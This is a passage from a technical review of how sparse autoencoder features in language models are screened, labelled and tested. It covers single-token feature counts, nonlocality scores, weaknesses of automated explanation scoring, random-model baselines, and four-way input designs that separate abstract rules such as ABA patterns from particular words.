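Cho and colleagues applied their criteria to 3.9 million features from six models: GPT-2 small, three Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The results for GPT-2 small show how much the count depends on the criteria:

| Gap ratio | Purity | Complete word required | Features found | Share of one layer's width | Share of all twelve layers |
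|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0.2 | ≥ 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ≥ 0.3 | ≥ 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| ≥ 0.3 | ≥ 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| ≥ 0.4 | ≥ 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues get their headline figure of 1.48% by dividing the 364 features they count across all twelve layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, the 364 are only about 0.12%.

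The complete-word condition also removes 91% of the features that pass the other two. Many of the removed features may respond to a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, which would still make them token-identity features. The count also depends on how much data is stored. It fell from 364 to 164 when Cho and colleagues exported the lists again with only ten entries per feature.

Of the 364 features, 331 are in the first layer, 17 are in the second and just one is in layer 8. Yet Dooms and Wilhelm found that a single token could activate 76% of the features in a public SAE for layer 8. The two results are compatible because the census includes only features dominated by one word, while Dooms and Wilhelm counted any feature that a single token could activate. Most features in that layer appear to have several tokens that can activate them, none of which dominates.

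Cho and colleagues also report that most single-token features respond to tokens of middling frequency. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, 66.5% of them respond to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% to the top 1,000. But the middle band contains nine times as many tokens as the top band. Per thousand tokens, the top band has about 19 features, the middle band 24 and the rarest tokens 2. This partly supports the idea that SAEs learn features for common tokens first, since rare tokens seldom have one, but the 1,000 most common tokens don't have more features per token than the next 9,000.

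The reported prevalence of single-token features falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The 0.47% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 0.50% reported for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B alone. A layer can't contain more single-token features than the whole model, so the two percentages must use different methods or denominators.

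The comparison between SAE families (collections trained with the same recipe) is even weaker. Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are 46 times as common in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing 0.14% by 46 gives 0.003%, or about one feature in a layer of 32,768. They attribute the near-absence of single-token features in LlamaScope to a conversion step that changed the activations.

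They therefore built a second detector that uses only weights. It compares each decoder direction with every token embedding and calculates the gap ratio from the two highest cosine similarities. It selects features whose gap ratio is in the top 1% for their layer and whose best similarity is above 0.2. It found 2,872 features in Llama-3.1-8B, and every one fired on its predicted token at least once in a sample of text, so the LlamaScope dictionaries evidently do contain token features.

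The second detector can select at most 1% of a layer's features. Cho and colleagues used it on eight kinds of SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in most of them. They conclude that the choice of activation function makes little difference there, but figures this close to the limit would look alike even if the choice mattered.

### Ablating the token features

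Cho and colleagues then ablated features that the weight-based detector had selected and measured how much the logit of each feature's token changed. For comparison, they ablated random features of similar strength from the same SAE. Ablating the selected features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE they tested.

The result was consistent across layers in most models. It held in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 31 of 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 9 of 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B with the GemmaScope SAEs.

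The size of the effect varies much more than its significance. The median change in the token's logit was −0.0024 for the GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B and −0.37 for the features in Llama-3.1-8B. If the other logits stay the same, this lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2% in Gemma and about 31% in Llama. Effects were also larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the average change with GemmaScope went from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last.

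Geometry alone could cause part of this, because the detector selects features whose decoders point towards a token's embedding, and removing such a direction may lower the token's logit whatever the feature does. As a control, Cho and colleagues ablated other features with the most similar alignment they could find. The single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of nine layers, but the effect of ablating the control features was not negligible. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features.

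The effect also depends on the dictionary. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", changed the logit by −0.38 with one SAE and −2.72 with another. A finding about whether a token feature matters is therefore specific to the SAE as well as the language model.

A feature that fires only on a repeated "dog" but writes mainly in the direction of "dog" could produce the same result, so these ablations can't show that the token alone makes a feature fire.

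### Measuring how much context a feature reads

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that, unlike those above, uses the text before the token on which a feature fires. The calculation takes a window of 128 tokens ending at a position $T$ where the feature fires, and then has three steps.

First, they measure the influence of each position $t$ by taking the gradient of the feature's activation $z$ with respect to the input embedding $x_t$ and squaring its length:

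$$J_t = \left\| \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\|^2$$

A large $J_t$ means that a slight change to the embedding at that position would change the activation a lot. Second, they divide by the total so that the influences add up to 1. Third, they take the entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The result is the feature's nonlocality in bits for that text. It is 0 if one position has all the influence and $\log_2 128 = 7$ if all 128 positions have equal influence. The final score is the average of this value over the 32 texts on which the feature fires most strongly.

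Suppose a feature fires on the last word of "dog cat dog", and the three words have influences of 1, 1 and 2. Their shares of the total are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the nonlocality, which is the entropy of these shares, is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. This is the entropy that 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 equally influential positions would have.

In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, equivalent to two positions. A feature for relative clauses has 3.1 bits, and one for conditional and uncertain language has 5.1, equivalent to about 34 positions. Another feature in the same layer has almost the same label, conditional language that indicates possibility, but a nonlocality of only 1.4 bits. It may well respond to a word such as "might", while the 5.1-bit feature depends on a much longer stretch of text, a difference you could not tell from their labels.

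In this model, the ranking of features by nonlocality is fairly stable across different kinds of text. Lin and colleagues compared Wikipedia text, school mathematics problems and Python code, and found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. In Llama-3-8B the average correlations were lower, between 0.40 and 0.61. Nonlocality rises through the first half of a model before levelling off, so scores are comparable only within the same layer. The method requires little human effort, but a full dictionary takes seven or eight hours on four high-end graphics processors.

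### How well nonlocality predicts the results of other tests

Lin and colleagues checked nonlocality against Ma and colleagues' token injection test on 100 candidate reasoning features from each of four layers of a DeepSeek-R1 model. In the table below, "token-driven" features responded strongly to injected tokens, and "context-dependent" features responded little or not at all. The AUC is the probability that a random context-dependent feature has higher nonlocality than a random token-driven one, so 0.5 is chance.

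| Layer | Rank correlation with injection effect | AUC | Mean, token-driven | Mean, context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.81 | 4.03 bits | 4.57 bits |
| 11 | −0.42 | 0.77 | 4.13 bits | 4.59 bits |
| 12 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 4.19 bits | 4.71 bits |
| 19 | −0.39 | 0.73 | 4.38 bits | 4.68 bits |

Nonlocality clearly helps predict the injection results, and it doesn't require a list of reasoning words. But the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. Even in layer 12, where the separation is best, the means are only half a bit apart, equivalent to 18 versus 26 positions. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the means would misclassify about a quarter of the features in layer 12 and a third in layer 19. The AUC also leaves out features that respond weakly or moderately to injection, which are probably harder to classify.

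The groups are an imperfect standard because a feature counts as "context-dependent" whenever the injected tokens fail to activate it, whether or not it encodes a rule. A closer test of abstraction is if the feature keeps firing after the text is paraphrased. Nonlocality had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with robustness to paraphrase, accounting for about 7% of the variation in ranks.

### Features that the screens misplace

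Nonlocality measures how much text a feature depends on, and some rules need very little. A feature that depends only on the three words of an ABA pattern can't score above $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, even if it detects the pattern in any words. That is far below the 4.2-bit average for token-driven features in layer 12 of the DeepSeek model. Other positions also influence real features somewhat, which raises their scores, but a cutoff at 4.5 bits would probably still reject a perfect ABA detector.

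The opposite error, mistaking a feature that counts words for one that encodes an abstract rule, is just as easy to make. Suppose a feature adds up evidence from food words and fires when a passage contains enough of them. If 60 words contribute equally, its nonlocality is high, at 5.9 bits, but it only counts words and would fire just as strongly if they were in random order.

Token concentration fails when a rule always applies at the same token. For example, a feature might fire on "=" when the two numbers before it are equal, as in "6 + 6 =" or "9 + 9 =". It fires for any number, but all its activation falls on "=", so its concentration is 1 and its entropy is 0. If each of these expressions takes four tokens, its nonlocality is also at most 2 bits.

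Five invented features show what happens when a researcher combines the two measures:

| The feature fires on | Token concentration | Nonlocality | Does it encode a relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | High | Low | No |
| "=" after two equal numbers | High | Low, at most 2 bits | Yes |
| Whatever follows "wait" | Low | Low | No |
| The last word of any ABA pattern | Low | Low, at most 1.6 bits | Yes |
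| Any word in a passage with many food words | Low | High | No |

The first two features have the same profile, and so do the third and fourth. Only one feature has low concentration and high nonlocality, the profile that might seem most abstract, and it is a word counter.

For each of a feature's top tokens, a researcher can also calculate how often the feature fires when that token appears. This rate can distinguish a "wait" detector, which fires on nearly every "wait", from a feature that fires on only a minority of equals signs. A low rate shows that the token alone isn't enough to activate the feature, but not what else is required, which could be a relation or just a particular preceding word.

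Discarding features because of low nonlocality or high concentration is therefore risky. The scores are more useful for choosing what to test first. If a feature fires on nearly every occurrence of one token, the first test is whether that token activates it in unrelated text. If it fires on many tokens but depends on only a few positions, the first test is to replace the words at those positions while keeping the relation between them. If it depends on a long passage, shuffling the words would show whether their order matters.

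## How automated explanations mistake token features for abstract ones

Screening shows which features to test first, but a test also needs a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. For a large dictionary, a language model usually writes this hypothesis, called a label, after reading some of the texts on which the feature fires. The label is sometimes much more abstract than the feature, and the usual scores may not reveal the mistake.

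### From activating texts to a score

Many projects use some version of the three-step pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues released as open-source code with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They first ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. Finally, a scorer model used the description to predict where the feature fires in other excerpts. Explaining a million features cost about $200.

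The excerpts shown to the explainer affect how abstract its description is. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the explainer often wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed to cover the weaker ones. When they used excerpts from every level of activation strength, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to be useful. The short excerpts also hide any rule that depends on text outside them.

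Three scores are common:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts an activation $\hat{a}_t$ for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole excerpts and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one.
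- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In positive examples the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in negative examples they are on other tokens.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives that the scorer accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

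### Random negatives hide the difference

Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on the token "wait" and nowhere else. Two possible explanations are "words about delay" and "the token *wait*". The test uses 100 excerpts that contain "wait" once and 100 on which the feature does not fire, each 20 tokens long. The scorer applies both explanations without error and counts "wait" as a word about delay.

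Few random excerpts mention delay. If 2 of the 100 random excerpts where the feature is inactive contain a word such as "postponed", a scorer using the explanation "words about delay" accepts all the positives and rejects 98 of the negatives, for a detection score of (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99. If the 100 negatives instead each contain one delay word other than "wait", the scorer wrongly accepts all of them, and the score falls to (1.00 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

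"The token *wait*" scores 1.00 on every version of the test. "Words about delay" scores as follows:

| Score | Random negatives | Negatives about delay, without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Simulation | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Fuzzing, one random token marked in each negative | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Fuzzing, the delay word marked in each negative | – | 0.50 |

Simulation scores fall less than detection scores because they also count the thousands of tokens on which the feature is correctly predicted to be inactive. Fuzzing scores hardly change when tokens are marked at random, because the marked token is usually a word such as "flight", which fits neither explanation.

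The researcher has to run the new excerpts through the model to check whether the feature fires on them. If the feature fired on "postponed" and the other delay words, these excerpts would count as positives, and the explanation "the token *wait*" would miss half of the 200 positives.

Paulo and colleagues suggest using fuzzing and detection together, because an explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Comparing the two scores doesn't help with an explanation like "words about delay", which passes both tests when the negative examples are random.

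The dictionary itself can supply difficult negatives with less effort. Delisle and Tan used texts on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. If the dictionary has a feature for "postponed" close to the one for "wait", texts that activate only the "postponed" feature would separate the token explanation from the abstract one. The method works only if the dictionary has such a neighbour.

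### How much a score depends on the explanation

Even a high score may be weak evidence for the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, without using the text or the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

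The rule works because the software marks about 1.9 tokens in a positive example and 3.6 in a negative one. Using the rule requires knowing in advance how many tokens are marked in the negative examples. A version that doesn't require this still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Simulation has a similar weakness. In 91.3% of the stored activating excerpts, the middle token has the strongest activation. Predicting 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732.

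The language models probably weren't exploiting the marks, since removing them left the average score of one model, a Llama, unchanged. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every such rule when the scorer is given the real explanation, but not when the scorer is given another feature's explanation. On excerpts cut at random positions, one scorer's average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given those of other features.

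Swapping explanations is a good check that the scorer uses them at all. But it wouldn't show that "words about delay" is a poor label for a "wait" feature, because that label is much closer to the truth than one from an unrelated feature.

Small differences between scores are also unreliable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

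$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

When they only reworded the explanations, this value was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two models, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew a new sample of activating texts from the same corpus, it was about zero for simulation in both models and below 0.2 for detection. A gap of 0.01 between two explanations of one feature, as in the example above, would be too small to distinguish from this noise.

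### Abstract labels on single words

A more direct test is to write new texts that match a label and check whether the feature fires on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features that fired on none of the new texts meant to activate them, even though their explanations scored above 0.9. The test may have caused three of these failures, because the relevant words came right at the start of the text.

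Two other projects generated texts from the labels and then looked for better labels. They are He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, and Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*. Their examples include the following:

| Model | Original label | Revised label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | "Hates" in film titles | He and colleagues |
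| Gemma-2-9B | Code syntax and web development | The Dart programming language | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative contractions with "n't" | "Can't" | Han and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Land-based habitats, animals and planets | The word "terrestrial" and its fragments | Han and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Java exceptions | The string "IllegalArgument" | Han and colleagues |

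GPT-5's original label fits any text that contains "hates", because "hates" is a third-person singular verb. But a sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate the feature at all. A sentence listing invented films, such as "She Hates Paris", gave an activation of 12.44, more than four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. So Neuronpedia's top texts didn't include the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

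The revised label may still be too abstract. The test sentence contained both "Hates" and the film titles, so it doesn't show whether the feature would activate without the titles. A capitalised "Hates" is rare elsewhere, and that token alone might be enough to activate the feature. Testing a newspaper headline such as "Mayor Hates New Bridge" would help to settle this. The Dart example has the same problem, because its test sentence contained several Dart programming terms.

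Correcting an explanation can also show that a word alone isn't enough to make a feature fire. Han and colleagues examined a Gemma-2-2B feature labelled as mentions of multithreading, especially locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The feature fired on such code in Python, C++ and Java but not on a sentence about locking a door, so the word "lock" alone can't explain its firing.

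### Faults in the feature, the explainer and the score

These examples don't show how common the mistake is, and the explainer isn't always the cause of a poor label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding the cause. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers, and each label had three scores.

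Three interpretability researchers sorted features into five categories. Each gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions extended them to the rest:

| Category | Source of the fault | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: the texts have no common pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
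| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed syntax: the label omits a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: the label omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |

The "missed syntax" category comes closest to the error of giving a token feature an abstract label. Estimates of its frequency range from 0.4% to 7% of the dictionary, but they depend on only three to six hand-labelled features per researcher, so the true frequency is unclear. The researchers judged each feature from a fixed set of activating texts. They could notice that one word kept recurring but couldn't check whether a different word would also activate the feature, so one of them asked for a way to enter new text.

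In one example of incoherent splitting, the first feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second fires on "state". Even with a correct label for each feature, a reader would notice the odd boundary between them only by comparing the two.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by score alone, to test how well the scores work without human judgment. This method labelled 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy, while the three researchers identified between 67% and 87%. The errors here come from the score itself, which can be high even when a reviewer can find no pattern in the feature.

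One of the tool's developers, working with a language model, made the reference labels for this comparison, so they reflect one person's standards. Across all five categories, each researcher's full set of labels matched the reference only slightly better than the scores did, mostly because the classifier extended the researchers' decisions poorly.

### Readable labels for random directions and random models

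People made similar mistakes when they labelled features themselves, before language models did it. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose BERT study found different meanings for the same neuron in different datasets, also tested random directions in the model's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. An apparent pattern in the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

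In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these neurons fired on all texts that referred to the proposed concept and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

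The most thorough test of this kind on SAEs is the one by Heap and colleagues. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | How it differs from the released model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random values replace all weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the embeddings and output vectors stay as trained |
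| Step 0 | The weights from before training began |
| Control | The trained weights, but each occurrence of a token gets fresh random noise as its embedding |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 features sampled from each SAE, with fuzzing as the main scoring method. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the overall pattern.

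Token entropy, the spread of a feature's activation over different tokens, rose with depth only in the trained models, so it did separate them from the randomised versions. Individual features from Pythia-6.9B show why the explanation scores did not. In the randomised versions, features that fired on few tokens tended to have the best scores. The trained model had such features too, but others fired on many different tokens and still had high scores.

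Some labels from the randomised models sound abstract. One feature activates on "small" in all its top texts, and its label is about adjectives of size and the things they describe. Another activates on "tasks", and its label is about responsibilities and jobs in a professional setting. A third activates on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the Starkville orchestra, and its label is about people or entities with authority. The first two features come from the version that kept its trained embeddings and the third from the version in which all weights were random, so in all three cases the layers after the embeddings had random weights.

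A fuzzing score measures how well a label picks out the tokens that activate a feature. A label about size does pick out "small" from random alternatives, so it can score highly. But a high score isn't evidence that the feature is abstract or that the model learned it.

The well-explained features with high token entropy are evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The study covers only one family of models, one collection of text and one explainer.

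*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparisons with randomised models as a routine check. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The choice of random model determines what the comparison tests. Keeping the trained embeddings, for example, tests whether a result was already present in them. In an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, comparison with a randomised model removed some false findings and made others much smaller. The paper still calls this check a low bar. A random baseline also provides little information about individual features, so it can't be used to determine whether one feature responds to verbs or to the token "Hates".

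### Explainers that test their own labels

For a single feature, the more useful fix is to let the explainer run experiments. In the method of Han and colleagues, GPT-5 reads a feature's top ten texts and proposes four explanations. It writes a test sentence for each, then sees how strongly the feature actually activates on it. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence. In one case, it changed "negative contractions" to "can't" after "won't" and "don't" failed to activate the feature.

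Han and colleagues measured the results in two ways. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation alone, that bring the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the top texts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on existing texts. They compared their method with Neuronpedia's standard one-step method, using GPT-5 for both. The averages over twelve combinations of model and layer are:

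| Measure | One-step explanation | With test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy almost doubled, while predictive accuracy rose only slightly. We would expect this if many one-step labels are too broad, because existing texts rarely contain the cases that would show this. However, the sample included only ten features from each layer.

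He and colleagues instead trained an explainer on this kind of feedback. Their model receives the feature's decoder direction and writes six candidate explanations. Another model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation across those texts. Training then makes high-scoring explanations more likely than lower-scoring ones.

On 300 unseen features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, this method achieved 58.4% generative accuracy, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Its advantage over GPT-5's labels was smaller, at four to six points depending on which of two reported baselines is used. The test also resembles the method's training goal, which favours it. The method did much worse in one layer of Gemma-2-27B, where only 26.6% of the sentences succeeded, although the other methods did even worse.

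Training on activation can make labels too narrow. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy improved, but the labels became worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. They conclude that rewarding the highest activation loses broader meaning.

A feature that encodes delay in general would activate on "wait", "postponed" and "held up until Friday". The label "the token *wait*" could still have a generative accuracy of 100%, because every sentence written from it would contain "wait" and activate the feature. To detect that the label is too narrow, the explainer also has to write sentences that the label excludes, such as "the flight was postponed until noon", and check whether the feature activates on them.

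## Building inputs that separate the rule from the words

A single sentence such as "the flight was postponed until noon" can rule out one wrong label. To measure how much a feature depends on a rule and how much on particular words, a researcher needs many texts in which the two vary independently. The simplest design uses four kinds of text: those with both the rule and the words, only the rule, only the words, and neither.

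### Writing the four texts

The first step is to write down rival hypotheses that each predict when the feature fires. For a feature labelled "backtracking", they might be "fires on the token *wait*", "fires when the text backtracks, in any words" and "fires when the text backtracks using *wait*". A hypothesis such as "relates to reconsidering" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

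The next step is to write texts in sets of four, such as this one:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracks | The total is 41. Wait, I skipped a row, so I must redo the sum. | The total is 41. Anna, I skipped a row, so I must redo the sum. |
| Doesn't backtrack | The total is 41. Wait, I have a pen, so I can record the sum. | The total is 41. Anna, I have a pen, so I can record the sum. |

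The four texts have the same length and structure, and they end in the same words. Length matters because a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. Words should also keep their positions across the texts, since some features depend on where a token appears.

This set is not enough on its own, because "redo" appears only in the texts that backtrack, so a feature for "redo" would look like a backtracking feature. Other sets should include texts that backtrack in other ways, for example by correcting a minus sign or returning to an earlier junction, so that no single word appears in every backtracking text.

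The researcher also has to decide in advance where to read the activation. Reading it at the last token keeps the starting embedding constant but would miss a "wait" detector, which fires several tokens earlier. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the second sentence would catch it, so it makes sense to record both values.

### Calculating the effects

Let $m_{11}$ be the mean activation on texts with both the rule and the cue, $m_{10}$ the mean with the rule only, $m_{01}$ with the cue only, and $m_{00}$ with neither. Three numbers describe the result:

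$$\text{rule effect} = \frac{(m_{11} - m_{01}) + (m_{10} - m_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{cue effect} = \frac{(m_{11} - m_{10}) + (m_{01} - m_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (m_{11} - m_{01}) - (m_{10} - m_{00})$$

The rule effect is the average change from adding the rule, and the cue effect is the average change from adding the cue. The interaction is how much more the rule adds when the cue is present than when it is absent.

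Suppose the four means are 8.0, 7.1, 0.9 and 0.4. Adding the rule raises the activation by 7.1 with the cue and by 6.7 without it, so the rule effect is 6.9 and the interaction is 0.4. The cue effect is only 0.7. This is the profile of an abstract rule feature. The next table compares it with three other invented features:

| Feature | Both | Rule only | Cue only | Neither | Rule effect | Cue effect | Interaction |
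|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract rule | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Token-specific rule | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Token identity | 8.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Rule or cue | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | −6.8 |

The token-specific rule feature shows why the design needs all four kinds of text. A researcher who tested the cue alone, for example by inserting "wait" into unrelated text, would measure 0.5 against 0.2 and conclude that the word hardly matters. They might then call the feature abstract, even though it almost never fires on backtracking without "wait".

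The last feature in the table has nearly the same rule and cue effects as the token-specific one, but it fires on either the rule or the cue alone, so only the interaction distinguishes the two. A large negative interaction can also mean that the texts without "wait" contain some other word that activates the feature.

A large positive interaction describes when a feature fires, but ReLU can produce one even if the effects of the rule and the cue word simply add. Suppose each adds 7.5 to the encoder's total, which is −7 when neither is present. The total is then 8 with both and 0.5 with either alone. ReLU turns the −7 into 0, so the interaction in the activations is 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 7. Before ReLU it is 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 7 = 0. The feature still needs both to fire strongly, but the values before ReLU show that the model may represent the rule separately from the cue word.

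The effects should be calculated for each set of four before they are averaged, because an average can hide differences between sets. If the rule effect averages 6.9 over 50 independent sets with a standard deviation of 3, its standard error is 3/√50 ≈ 0.42, and a 95% interval runs from about 6.1 to 7.7. The individual activations matter too, because a rule-only mean of 7.1 could come from a feature that fires at about 7 on every text or from one that fires at 10 on 71% of texts and is silent on the rest. In the second case, the wording probably still affects the feature.

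### ABA and ABB with the same words

Nobody can write about backtracking while holding every other word constant. Repetition patterns allow much tighter control, because they depend only on which tokens match. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, define the patterns for three tokens $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as

$$\text{ABA}: \neg eq(\alpha, \beta) \land eq(\alpha, \gamma) \qquad \text{ABB}: \neg eq(\alpha, \beta) \land eq(\beta, \gamma)$$

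Here $eq$ is true if two tokens are the same, $\neg$ means "not" and $\land$ means "and". Neither definition refers to a particular token, whereas a definition of the phrase "cat dog" has to refer to two, with $\beta$ standing for "cat" and $\gamma$ for "dog".

Any two words $x$ and $y$ give an ABA text, "$x\,y\,x$", and a matching ABB text, "$y\,x\,x$", just as "dog" and "cat" did earlier. A single pair can't rule out a phrase detector, so the remedy is to use many pairs. Twenty single-token words give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and each pair gives one text of each pattern. A feature read at the last word would then fire on the following numbers of texts:

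| What the feature detects | ABA texts, out of 380 | ABB texts, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| The token "dog" | 19 | 19 |
| The phrase "cat dog" | 1 | 0 |
| ABA, but only with "dog" repeated | 19 | 0 |
| ABA with any words | 380 | 0 |

It helps to arrange the ABA activations in a grid, with a row for each repeated word and a column for each middle word. A phrase detector is active in one cell, a token-specific rule feature is active across one row, and an abstract feature is active everywhere except the diagonal, where the two words would be the same.

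Even a full grid doesn't establish that the rule is ABA. Just as a supposed ABB feature might respond to any immediate repetition, a supposed ABA feature might fire whenever the last two words differ. Weyde and Kopparti's experiments use all five patterns that three words can form, and the same five can separate these rules:

| Rule | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ABA | silent | silent | fires | silent | silent |
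| Third word equals first | fires | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| Third word differs from second | silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |

A feature that follows any of the three rules is abstract, but only one deserves the label "ABA".

### Held-out and invented words

When researchers search a whole dictionary for a feature that separates ABA texts from ABB texts, some features will pass by luck. Suppose each feature fires at random on half of all texts. With five pairs of words, each used in one ABA text and one ABB text, a feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on every ABA text and no ABB text. About 16 features in a dictionary of 16,384 would pass. Researchers should therefore test a feature on different words from the ones they used to select it.

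Testing on new words can reveal failures that don't appear with familiar ones. Weyde and Kopparti trained several older kinds of small neural network to tell ABA from ABB, using half of a 12-letter alphabet. The networks classified every training example correctly but scored 50%, which is chance, on the other half of the alphabet. Another experiment used the same letters in training and testing but held out particular combinations. If "ded" was in the test, "ede" was in the training data. The networks scored 50% again. Modern language models do much better on such patterns, but a feature can still have the same weakness.

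Words should also swap roles, as they do in the 380 pairs. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. Each problem had one complete example and two words of another, and the model supplied the missing word. In some training sets, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Models trained on these sets still scored close to 100% on new problems with the same restriction.

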